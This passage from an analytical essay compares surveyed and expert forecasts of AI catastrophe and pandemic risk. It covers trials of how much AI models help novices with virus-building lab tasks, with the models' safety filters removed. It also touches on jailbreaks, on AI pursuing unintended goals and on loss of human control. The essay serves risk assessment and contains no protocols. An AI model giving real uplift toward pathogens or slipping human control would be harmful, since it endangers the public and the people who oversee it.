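| LEAP experts, 2026 | 10% | 5% | 5% |
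| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| AIRO models, 2026 | 19% | 12.3% | 6.7% |

The AI figures differ by a factor of almost six, but the remainders all lie between 5% and 7%. In LEAP, the remainder doesn't seem to depend on AI progress at all. For slow progress, an AI risk of 2% and an AI share of 30% imply a total of about 6.7%, which leaves 4.7%. The experts apparently think of faster AI as adding a new danger on top of the old ones, rather than making the old ones better or worse. (Or they count whatever AI makes worse as AI risk.)

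Subtracting AI risk from total risk slightly understates the risk from other causes, because AI and something else could both cause a catastrophe before 2100. If these risks are independent, the LEAP experts' 5% becomes 5.3% and the models' 6.7% becomes 7.6%. The medians in each row may also come from different people. Neither problem matters much here.

A more serious limitation is that the remainder includes nuclear war, asteroids and every other danger, so it is only an upper limit on the risk from pandemics. The XPT's superforecasters put the risk from pathogens at 1.8%, about a quarter of their remainder, and the risk from nuclear war at 4%. If LEAP's experts divided their remainder in the same proportions, the risk from pandemics would be about 1.3%, roughly a quarter of the AI figure, but there is no particular reason to think they do. The upper limit also covers only pandemics that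 the experts wouldn't blame on AI, so the risk from an AI-designed pathogen may be counted in the AI figure instead.

The exponent that Marani and colleagues fitted to epidemics before 1945 implies a 4% chance by 2100 of a natural epidemic that kills a tenth of humanity. Someone who accepted that figure and the superforecasters' 4% for nuclear war would put the combined risk at about 8% before adding engineered pathogens. The ceiling rules this out, so the typical LEAP expert must think at least one of those figures is too high.

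### A Delphi study with a much lower threshold

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives larger numbers for AI. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive research contributions.

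The experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was in the five years to September 2030. They did this for two scenarios, one in which companies and governments carry on as they are, and one in which they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The table gives the mean probability of catastrophic harm for five of the risks.

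| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI that pursues unintended goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10%. LEAP's experts gave AI catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030, about one seventieth of the highest figure in the table. Different definitions probably explain most of that gap. Saeri and colleagues counted harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, did more than $100 billion of damage, or was comparable but intangible, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. LEAP's threshold for deaths is more than 800 times as high.

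The $100 billion damage threshold may contribute more to Saeri and colleagues' estimates than the threshold of a million deaths. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some AI risks already do more damage than that every year. Inequality and environmental harm are among the five risks that stayed above 10% even with pragmatic efforts, and either seems more likely to cost $100 billion by 2030 than to kill a million people. LEAP's question about major harm uses the same financial threshold, and its answers are closer to Saeri and colleagues' estimates. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050 and a 50% chance that, if it happens, it will happen by 2035, which implies a chance of about 31% by 2035.

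There are other reasons not to read the table as a set of death forecasts. It reports means, not medians, and its categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues note that AI that helps someone make a bioweapon would plausibly fit under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If 18 risks of 10% each were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But because one event could belong to several categories, the true total might be little higher than the largest single figure. The researchers didn't ask for a total and warn against inferring one.

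The researchers also acknowledge that the experts weren't forecasters with track records, that some had nominated themselves, and that each rated the areas they worked in, where they may be especially worried. Of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey.

The study provides almost no basis for comparing AI risk with pandemic risk. It puts biological weapons in the same category as malware, nuclear weapons and autonomous drones, and it does not cover pandemics not involving AI.

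### Surveys of AI researchers

Researchers who build AI have answered questions about its dangers for more than a decade. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts about the timing and risks of advanced AI (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The respondents expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI within 30 years.

Grace and colleagues ran a much larger survey in 2023, with 2,778 AI researchers. In one question, they asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 answers.

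That 5% equals the LEAP experts' median for 2100, but the two groups answered different questions. The researchers' question had no deadline and included futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. LEAP's question covered only the period to 2100 and included disasters that 90% of humanity survives.

Grace and colleagues asked about extinction in several ways. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. On the question where 51.4% did so, the median must have been at least 10%, or at least double the figure people usually quote from this survey.

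More than two years later, the organizers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a version of the same question. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, and the mean was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to self-selection, since people who attend an event on AI and extinction tend to be worried already. Changes to the wording and two years of progress in AI may have added to it. The result is better evidence of who attends such events than of the risk from AI, and similar selection may affect the estimates that follow.

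### Personal estimates from AI company staff

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, a former employer, of gambling with people's lives. Coxon wrote that the people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act in line with human intentions, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at over 10%. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that Hubinger considers today's models a low risk but worries about later ones that could improve themselves. Maxwell's article attaches the condition "without proper safeguards" to the 10% estimate, but the post it quotes does not.

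Other estimates soon followed. Klainerman lists two, and the table also includes some from better-known people, which Scribner (2026) collected in *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Deadline or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | All humans die | Ten years |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction | None stated |
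| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (as reported) | 70% | Extinction | Three years, with no regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10% to 25% | A catastrophic outcome | None stated |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | "Doom" | None stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10% to 20% | "Doom" | None stated |

Hubinger's estimate is the easiest to compare with LEAP because it has a deadline. If the yearly risk is constant between 2030 and 2050, the panel's medians imply about a 0.8% chance of an AI catastrophe by September 2036. Hubinger's figure is at least 12 times as high, even though it is for a worse outcome. If one AI catastrophe in four ends in extinction, as the medians of the XPT's AI experts imply, the ratio rises to about 50.

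The rest of the table is harder to use. As Scribner points out, some people mean extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control. Reports can even differ on what one person's estimate means. Scribner describes Amodei's as the chance of a catastrophic outcome, but the Forecasting Research Institute describes it as a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. Marcus Williams's 70% is a conditional forecast, so someone who thinks regulation is likely could agree with it and still put the overall risk far lower. Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

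Some insiders avoid giving numbers. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. That phrase could mean anything from 1% to 50%.

Klainerman, a mathematician, thinks the fear of extinction is widely exaggerated. He argues that a runaway superintelligence requires AI that keeps improving itself without human help, and that nothing built so far comes close. Existing systems can improve parts of their own machinery, but only within a framework and toward goals that people have set. He compares this to biologists who can make many components of a cell but can't assemble them into a living cell. If he is right, estimates like Hubinger's, which depend on self-improving systems, are too high. His argument applies much less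 to the other route that Scribner describes, in which people use powerful AI to make weapons.

People at AI companies see new systems before anyone else, which is a good reason to listen to them. But LEAP's panel also includes people from AI companies, and its median is much lower than these figures. A panel's organizers choose whom to ask and count every answer, whereas in September people chose whether to post a number, and a researcher who put the risk at 0.5% had little reason to do so.

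Apart from its ten-year time frame, Hubinger's 10% estimate is not unusual, since at least a third of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave 10% or more.

None of these personal estimates comes with a comparable estimate for pandemics. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement, which Klainerman quotes, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no probability for any of the three.

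## Forecasts of epidemics caused by people with AI's help

Since 2025, forecasters have also estimated how AI changes the risk of human-caused epidemics. The median biosecurity expert put the chance of one that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities. AI turned out to have at least one of those abilities already. A laboratory trial later found that AI helped novices much less than forecasters had expected, and the forecasters lowered their estimates slightly. These forecasts include epidemics thousands of times smaller than a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

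### The 2025 biosecurity survey

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published its survey of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people, then estimated it again for 13 scenarios about what AI models could do by early 2026. The table gives the experts' median estimates for two of these scenarios, and for one of them with safeguards added.

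| Assumption | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar.

The 1.5% is oddly higher than the 1.25%. A world in which half of all non-experts can make influenza should be more dangerous than one in which AI can answer questions about failed experiments, which is only a step toward helping people make a virus. With 46 experts, the difference could be noise. Some may also have thought that an AI that matches top virologists would help skilled people as well as amateurs. The two answers may mostly reflect a general belief that capable AI makes an epidemic four or five times as likely, largely regardless of its specific abilities.

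The forecast assumes that two kinds of safeguards are in force. AI companies keep their most capable models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. Major economies also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The experts' median forecasts imply that these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. The forecast doesn't cover how likely governments and companies are to adopt them.

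#### A threshold that AI had already passed

Most of the experts expected AI to gain the abilities described in the survey between 2030 and 2040. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full study, reports that the median respondent expected AI to match the top team on the troubleshooting test only after 2030. The institute then ran the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched a top team by April 2025. AI has probably also passed a second threshold, for long written answers about biological threats.

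The conditional forecast does not necessarily mean that the experts' estimate should now be 1.5%, because it can also reflect what the condition would imply about the rest of the world. Someone who expects AI to pass a test after 2030, and is told to assume that it passes by early 2026, may infer that AI in general is improving much faster than they thought, and part of the increase from 0.3% to 1.5% could come from that inference. When AI does pass the test early, the same person might instead decide that the test was a poor measure of danger.

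A later survey suggests that the typical forecaster doesn't believe the fivefold higher figure of 1.5%. The institute questioned another 77 people in August 2025 or later, after it had published the o3 result, and their median for 2028 was still 0.3%. These were different people, and some may not have known about the result, so the survey doesn't show whether the first group changed their minds.

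### A laboratory trial with novices

According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear how much this would help a novice do laboratory work in practice.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of that question. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, to work alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together model the work of building a virus. In one group, 76 participants could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before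 the random assignment, and the scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three tasks the researchers considered essential. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no AI (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate is wide, running from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

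The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though only one difference came close to statistical significance. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled the data from all five tasks. It suggests that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but not against a modest one.

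Participants without AI became more convinced during the trial that it would have helped them, while those with AI came to think it had helped less. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

Success in the trial wouldn't have shown that a novice could make a dangerous pathogen. The virus it used is simpler to build than influenza and can't replicate by itself. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, which an amateur might struggle to set up.

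### What forecasters expected, and how they reacted

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of 77 people about this trial. Respondents predicted the share of participants who would complete all three essential tasks. The last column of the table divides the predicted share for the AI group by that for the internet group.

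| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest to both success rates, the virologists were furthest away, and the 30 biosecurity experts were in between. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the answers, this order held in more than three-quarters of the samples. But the groups are small, and none of the differences the researchers tested was statistically significant.

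The virologists' main mistake was overestimating novices. They expected almost a third of them to succeed with only the internet, perhaps because people who do such work every day forget how hard it was to learn. Their median forecasts imply that AI would multiply the success rate by only 1.3, which is closer to the actual ratio than the superforecasters' factor of two. The superforecasters predicted the trial's numbers better, but it is less clear that they were better at judging how much AI helps.

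Three months later, the researchers told the forecasters the trial's result and showed them one another's predictions. They then asked again how likely it was that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 people who replied, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% overall, and from 0.18% to 0.10% among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's result most accurately.

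Individual forecasts varied widely around these medians. In the first survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. The range was much narrower in the second survey. The trial may have resolved some disagreements, but people who have just seen everyone else's answers may also move toward the middle without learning anything about the risk.

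#### How much a better result would matter

The forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed, but 5.2% did. Their answers about future trials help explain why their outbreak forecast fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median outbreak forecast was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% succeeded while the internet group stayed at 5%, and 1.3% if 50% of the AI group succeeded.

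A simple model fits these answers well. It assumes that about a third of today's risk, or 0.1% a year, comes from people whom AI could help in the way the trial measures, and that this part grows in proportion to their success rate. The other 0.2% would come from laboratory accidents, governments and experts who need no help. Five times as many successes would raise the total to 0.7%, and ten times as many to 1.2%, close to the forecasters' 1.3%. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, but their numbers are consistent with novices accounting for only a minority of today's risk.

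The forecasters didn't expect such dramatic results. Their median prediction was that if the trial were repeated, 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Many of the same people had just overestimated AI in the laboratory, but forecasters in the July 2025 survey had underestimated it on written tests, so neither error reliably shows which way the next forecast will be wrong.

### Evidence from other trials and newer models

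Trials that use only computers have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered difficult biology questions and did coding tasks, with or without AI. Their accuracy was over 17% with AI and about 5% without it. That makes the AI group about 3.5 times as accurate; the paper's figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds. On the troubleshooting test from the 2025 survey, novices' average score rose from 5% to 28% with AI.

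The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) takes the contrast as a sign that AI may help considerably more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. The laboratory evidence depends heavily on one trial. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a paper on testing AI models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers, lists human trials since 2023, including two other laboratory trials that had only eight and ten participants.

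The models in Hong and colleagues' trial, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, are now several generations old, and there is little evidence on newer ones. In November 2026 the AI developer Reflection published a small trial of its Beam model. Novices wrote plans for a hypothetical exercise but did no laboratory work. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with an existing model, Kimi K3, to see whether releasing Beam would add to the danger. It concludes that neither model materially helps novices.

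That conclusion is stronger than the trial can support. Reflection acknowledges that the sample was small and that one participant's result was a significant outlier. These are reasons to doubt a negative finding as much as a positive one. The company is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models, and Active Site plans to repeat its own study. Until those results arrive, forecasts for 2028 have to rely on laboratory evidence about models from mid-2025.

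### Building the yearly risk from components

Asking people for one overall probability makes it hard to see where they disagree. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, breaks the risk into parts instead. The model covers only "lone wolf" attacks, by at most five people whom no state or terrorist organization directs. It counts an attack as an epidemic if more than 10,000 people die within three years. The six components are:

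- **A**, the number of people with a given level of training and enough resources
- **L**, the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
- **O**, the share of those who could do so without being caught or stopped
- **R**, the share who would try in a given year
- **E**, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic
- **D**, the number of deaths if it does

For each group of people, the chance of an epidemic in a year is approximately

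P = A × L × O × R × E

Righetti adds up the results for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with science or engineering degrees, and everyone else with the resources to try. The sixth component, D, converts the total into expected deaths. Because every input is uncertain, he ran the calculation 100,000 times, each time drawing every input from a plausible range.

In the main AI scenario, a randomized trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make influenza virus from 1% to 11%, and a panel of security experts judges attack plans made with AI's help to be satisfactory. The table compares this scenario with the present, before any new safeguards.

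| | Baseline | With AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| 90% range for the yearly chance | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 13% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Reviewers' median for the yearly chance | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only about sevenfold because Righetti assumes that people with biology doctorates are the most likely to try. Under his central values, they account for roughly three-quarters of the baseline risk, although they are by far the smallest group. With AI's help, science graduates become the largest source of risk.

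Righetti's estimate depends partly on his assumption that people without a biology doctorate would be twice as likely to try to cause an epidemic if they knew AI could help them succeed. Without that increase, his central values give about 0.7% a year instead of roughly 1%. Some of the 11 reviewers declined to raise the likelihood of an attempt, one because it seemed "too speculative". There is little data to test the assumption, since no terrorist has deliberately caused an epidemic.

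Six of the reviewers were experts in relevant fields and five were superforecasters. They disagreed about other components too. One thought AI could be an even stronger catalyst than Righetti assumed, while another said the cost of equipment and materials would still limit what an amateur could do. Their medians were close to Righetti's, but he had shown them his estimates and reasoning first, so they may have anchored on his numbers. The model also isn't independent of the July 2025 survey, because Righetti used the survey for some of his inputs and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended the five superforecasters from among the survey's participants.

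In a second scenario, AI or some other technology also helps attackers find a virus as dangerous as COVID-19. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises slightly further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year. AI's ability to help people make known viruses therefore matters most for how often epidemics happen, while its ability to identify worse ones matters more for how many people die.

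Hong and colleagues' trial, which Righetti co-authored, didn't find the ten-point gain that the main scenario requires, even on easier tasks. But it can't quite rule one out, because the confidence interval for AI's effect on the success rate extends to a gain of nearly 11 points.

### Why these are not forecasts of catastrophe

In early February 2026, participants in a crowd forecast by the American research organization RAND's Forecasting Initiative gave a 7% chance that human bioengineering would cause a "biological event of high consequence" before January 1, 2030. That is about 1.8% a year, six times the experts' 0.3%. But the question also covers epidemics among animals and plants, so a crop disease that killed nobody could qualify.

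The table sets these forecasts next to one from the XPT that uses the 10% threshold.

| Forecast | Smallest event that counts | Period | Assumption about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 experts, 0.3% | Over 100,000 deaths | 2028 | None |
| 46 experts, 1.5% | Over 100,000 deaths | 2028 | Matches top virologists on a test |
| Righetti, 1.0% | Over 10,000 deaths, lone attackers only | One year | Helps with laboratory work and planning |
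| RAND crowd, 7% | Major human, animal or plant epidemic | February 2026 to 2029 | None |
| XPT superforecasters, 0.8% | A tenth of humanity, engineered pathogens only | 2022 to 2100 | None |

The death threshold matters most, since a tenth of humanity is 8,200 times the experts' 100,000. Comparing the two requires knowing what share of epidemics that kill 100,000 people go on to kill 820 million. The power laws that researchers have fitted to recorded epidemics give very different estimates, from one in 23 with Corral's exponent of 0.35 to about one in 13,000 with the 1.05 found for outbreaks between 1960 and 2015. If the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at the experts' threshold stayed at 0.3%, the chance of one that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 would be between 0.002% and 0.9%.

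Righetti notes that forecasters in the July 2025 survey, especially the experts, thought human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were far less likely than Marani and colleagues' curve for past epidemics implies. So they don't seem to expect deliberate epidemics to be deadlier than natural ones. Natural epidemics may still be a poor model for deliberate ones, since an attacker could choose or design an unusually deadly pathogen.

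The forecasts also cover different periods, from a single year to most of a century, and two of them assume particular advances in AI. For example, someone who accepts Righetti's medians but gives his main scenario a 20% chance would put the yearly risk at about 0.3% rather than 1%.

### Where superforecasters and experts agree

Superforecasters and experts gave similar median forecasts for human-caused epidemics in the July 2025 survey and in Righetti's review. In the XPT, the AI experts' median forecast for an AI catastrophe was almost six times the superforecasters'. The two groups may agree more closely about epidemics because laboratory accidents and past weapons programs give them some shared evidence, or because the threshold for an epidemic was lower than for a catastrophe.

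The XPT offers some support for the second explanation. Williams reports that biorisk experts' and superforecasters' estimates for engineered pathogens differ by a factor of 2.6 for an epidemic that kills 1% of humanity and by a factor of 100 for extinction. Two groups could therefore agree about epidemics with 100,000 deaths and still disagree sharply about catastrophes.

In Righetti's review, though, the disagreement was much larger within each group than between the groups, and for several components some reviewers gave 90% ranges that didn't overlap.

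## How wording, sampling and averaging move the numbers

In a public survey, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. When researchers asked the same group again in a different format, the median was 1 in 30 million. The choice of participants and the method of averaging usually have smaller effects. But they may matter more when comparing AI with pandemics, because they can raise the estimate for one risk without raising the other.

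### Percentages and odds

Alongside the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They were mostly from the UK and the US, according to Williams, and answered some of the tournament's questions without explaining their reasoning.

When respondents first answered in percentages, their median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were 5% from any cause, 2% from AI and 2% from nuclear war. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that these results were similar enough to the tournament's that he wondered whether the institute could have just asked random people on the internet.

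The institute then gave the same group ten examples of events with known probabilities, from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to rare events such as dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time it asked people to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Extinction by 2100 | Public, in percentages | Public, in odds | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
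| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 1% | 6% |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 0.38% | 3% |

The median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, and the median for AI by a factor of 600,000. The institute introduced the odds format and the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects. When it removed the least likely examples in a later version, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger thinks these people may be badly calibrated, or may only have wanted to say that the risk is very low.

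The ratio between the two risks changed much less than their absolute sizes. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages and 50% when they answered in odds. That is mildly reassuring for anyone who cares mainly about the ratio. But both medians in odds are close to the 1 in 10 million for the newborn president, so people may have put everything that seemed very unlikely near the bottom of the list.

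### Why small probabilities are easy to move

In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal blames anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. In one well-known experiment, people gave higher estimates of the number of African countries in the United Nations after a roulette wheel landed on a high number.

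Percentages and odds bring different numbers to mind. In everyday life, people use percentages for things like elections and rain, and tend to choose round numbers of 1% or more. Hardly anyone says "0.00001%" for a very unlikely event; people use odds instead, which they know from lotteries and lightning. Asking for a percentage therefore pulls answers up toward 1%, while asking for odds pulls them down toward one in a million. As titotal points out, at least one of the public's two sets of answers must be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

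Educated people can also have very different ideas of what counts as a low probability. Karger recalls a podcast where Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be optimistic about the risk of AI causing extinction. When asked if that meant the chance was zero, she said no, maybe 15%.

A wish to seem humble can also raise estimates. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and is asked the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. He thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that there won't be one, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which is about 700 times lower. He was wrong to infer from his ignorance that the chance must be at least a few percent.

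Asking people about a tiny risk may inflate their estimates of it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* notes that people usually treat a tiny probability as zero, but give it too much weight once asked to think about it.

These habits can also distort the ratio between two risks. Suppose someone believes one danger has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction and another a 0.001% chance, but feels 1% is the smallest sensible answer. She writes 1% for both, which hides the hundredfold difference. Something like this may have happened in the public survey, where AI and nuclear war had the same median for 2100. When the research group Rethink Priorities asked a different sample in 2023 to pick the most likely cause of extinction from a list, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI.

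The XPT's biorisk experts gave a median of exactly 1% for extinction from an engineered pathogen. If some of them rounded up to 1%, the experts' 3-to-1 ratio of AI risk to disease risk is too low. The superforecasters' median for the same question was 0.01%, so they were clearly willing to go below 1%.

Comparisons with familiar rare events can also raise estimates. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the actual figure of around 1 in 50,000. This is only one anecdote, but it shows how a reference point could make an estimate more accurate instead of just moving it closer to another number.

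### Would experts and superforecasters move as far?

As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the odds format on superforecasters or experts, though Karger said it might. One of its employees, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on them than on the public, because most of the experts had settled views before the tournament and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If the format lowered the AI experts' 3% by a factor of 1,000, far less than the public's shift, the result would be about 1 in 33,000.

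Some indirect evidence suggests that familiarity with a subject makes people less likely to change their estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that a talk and a discussion raised the audience's median estimate from 50% to 70%, and that people who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their answers most. The XPT's participants, by contrast, barely changed one another's minds in four months. But an expert who is good at resisting arguments could still be influenced by an anchor.

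The XPT's question about when humanity will go extinct offers another partial check. The experts' median answers imply a 5% chance by 2080, and their direct estimate was 6% by 2100. The superforecasters' answers imply a 5% chance by 2250, and their direct estimate was 1% by 2100. Each group's answers to these two quite different questions are therefore broadly consistent. But 5% is a familiar percentage, so this is little evidence of how they would answer in "1 in X" form.

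Karger described an experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, that asks about rare events with known frequencies, such as lightning deaths, in several ways and checks which way produces the most accurate answers. The first few hundred responses suggested that some methods work better than others. Even a clear winner might not work as well for AI extinction, which has no base rate.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

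In late 2025, readers of LEAP's first results found a different kind of wording problem. The Forecasting Research Institute had reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress. But the survey had asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would say, in December 2030, that each scenario was the closest match to reality. It hadn't asked for the probability of either scenario.

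A predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. In the same way, two LEAP panelists could both answer 23% while holding very different beliefs:

- The first is certain that the panel will split, with 23% of its members choosing "rapid".
- The second sees a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone chooses "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody does.

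The two panelists' answers are indistinguishable, although the first is sure that "rapid" will not be the majority's choice and the second thinks there is nearly a one-in-four chance that it will be the unanimous choice.

The critics also objected that the institute had left out the words "closest match". The world could match the rapid scenario more closely than the other scenarios without most of its details coming true. The institute accepted the criticism and changed both the report and the announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to pick the rapid scenario.

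The mistake didn't directly affect any estimate of catastrophe, but it means the 23% can't be used to weight LEAP's later forecasts about rapid progress. The XPT avoided this problem by asking participants separately for their own beliefs and for their predictions of other people's answers.

### Who agrees to take part

The XPT recruited its experts partly through organizations that work on existential risk. In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. Karger calls the group "a convenience sample" of people willing to spend four months on the project, and doesn't claim it represents experts in general.

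This kind of recruitment probably raises the estimates for both risks. People who think that AI or disease has almost no chance of ending humanity are unlikely to build careers around preventing it or give up months to discuss it. In the XPT, people who worried more about AI also tended to worry more about disease, so recruiting people who fear one danger would tend to raise the estimates for both.

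There are reasons to think selection raises the AI figure more than the pandemic figure, which would inflate the ratio between them. The effective altruism movement, which supplied many of the experts, has long treated AI as the largest existential risk, and its best-known estimates, Ord's, put the risk from AI at three times the risk from pandemics. AI specialists also disagree widely, so the estimate depends heavily on which of them volunteer. In a 2021 survey of 44 people working on long-term AI risk, the median chance that AI would make the future drastically worse than it could have been was 30%. In Grace and colleagues' much broader survey of AI researchers, the median for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control was 5%. The two outcomes differ, but probably not enough to explain a sixfold gap.

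No similar pair of surveys exists for pandemics, so it is hard to say how much the selection of experts raised the biorisk figures. The final medians came from only seven biorisk experts, and similar recruitment could have affected those medians just as strongly.

High estimates from people who study a danger aren't necessarily biased. Some of them may have become worried because of what they learned, and a sample without them would be less informed. A survey of opinions can't distinguish these people from those who entered the field because they were already afraid.

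Even when a survey invites a broad group of researchers, who chooses to reply can still skew the results. Only 17% of the AI researchers invited to a 2022 survey answered it, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. LEAP's membership is broader than the XPT's, and its first three surveys found little difference between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of these groups, 7.8% were statistically significant, not much more than the 5% expected by chance. Those questions were about AI's progress and effects, so the professions could still disagree about catastrophe. But the result suggests that an interest in existential risk may affect people's estimates more than their profession does.

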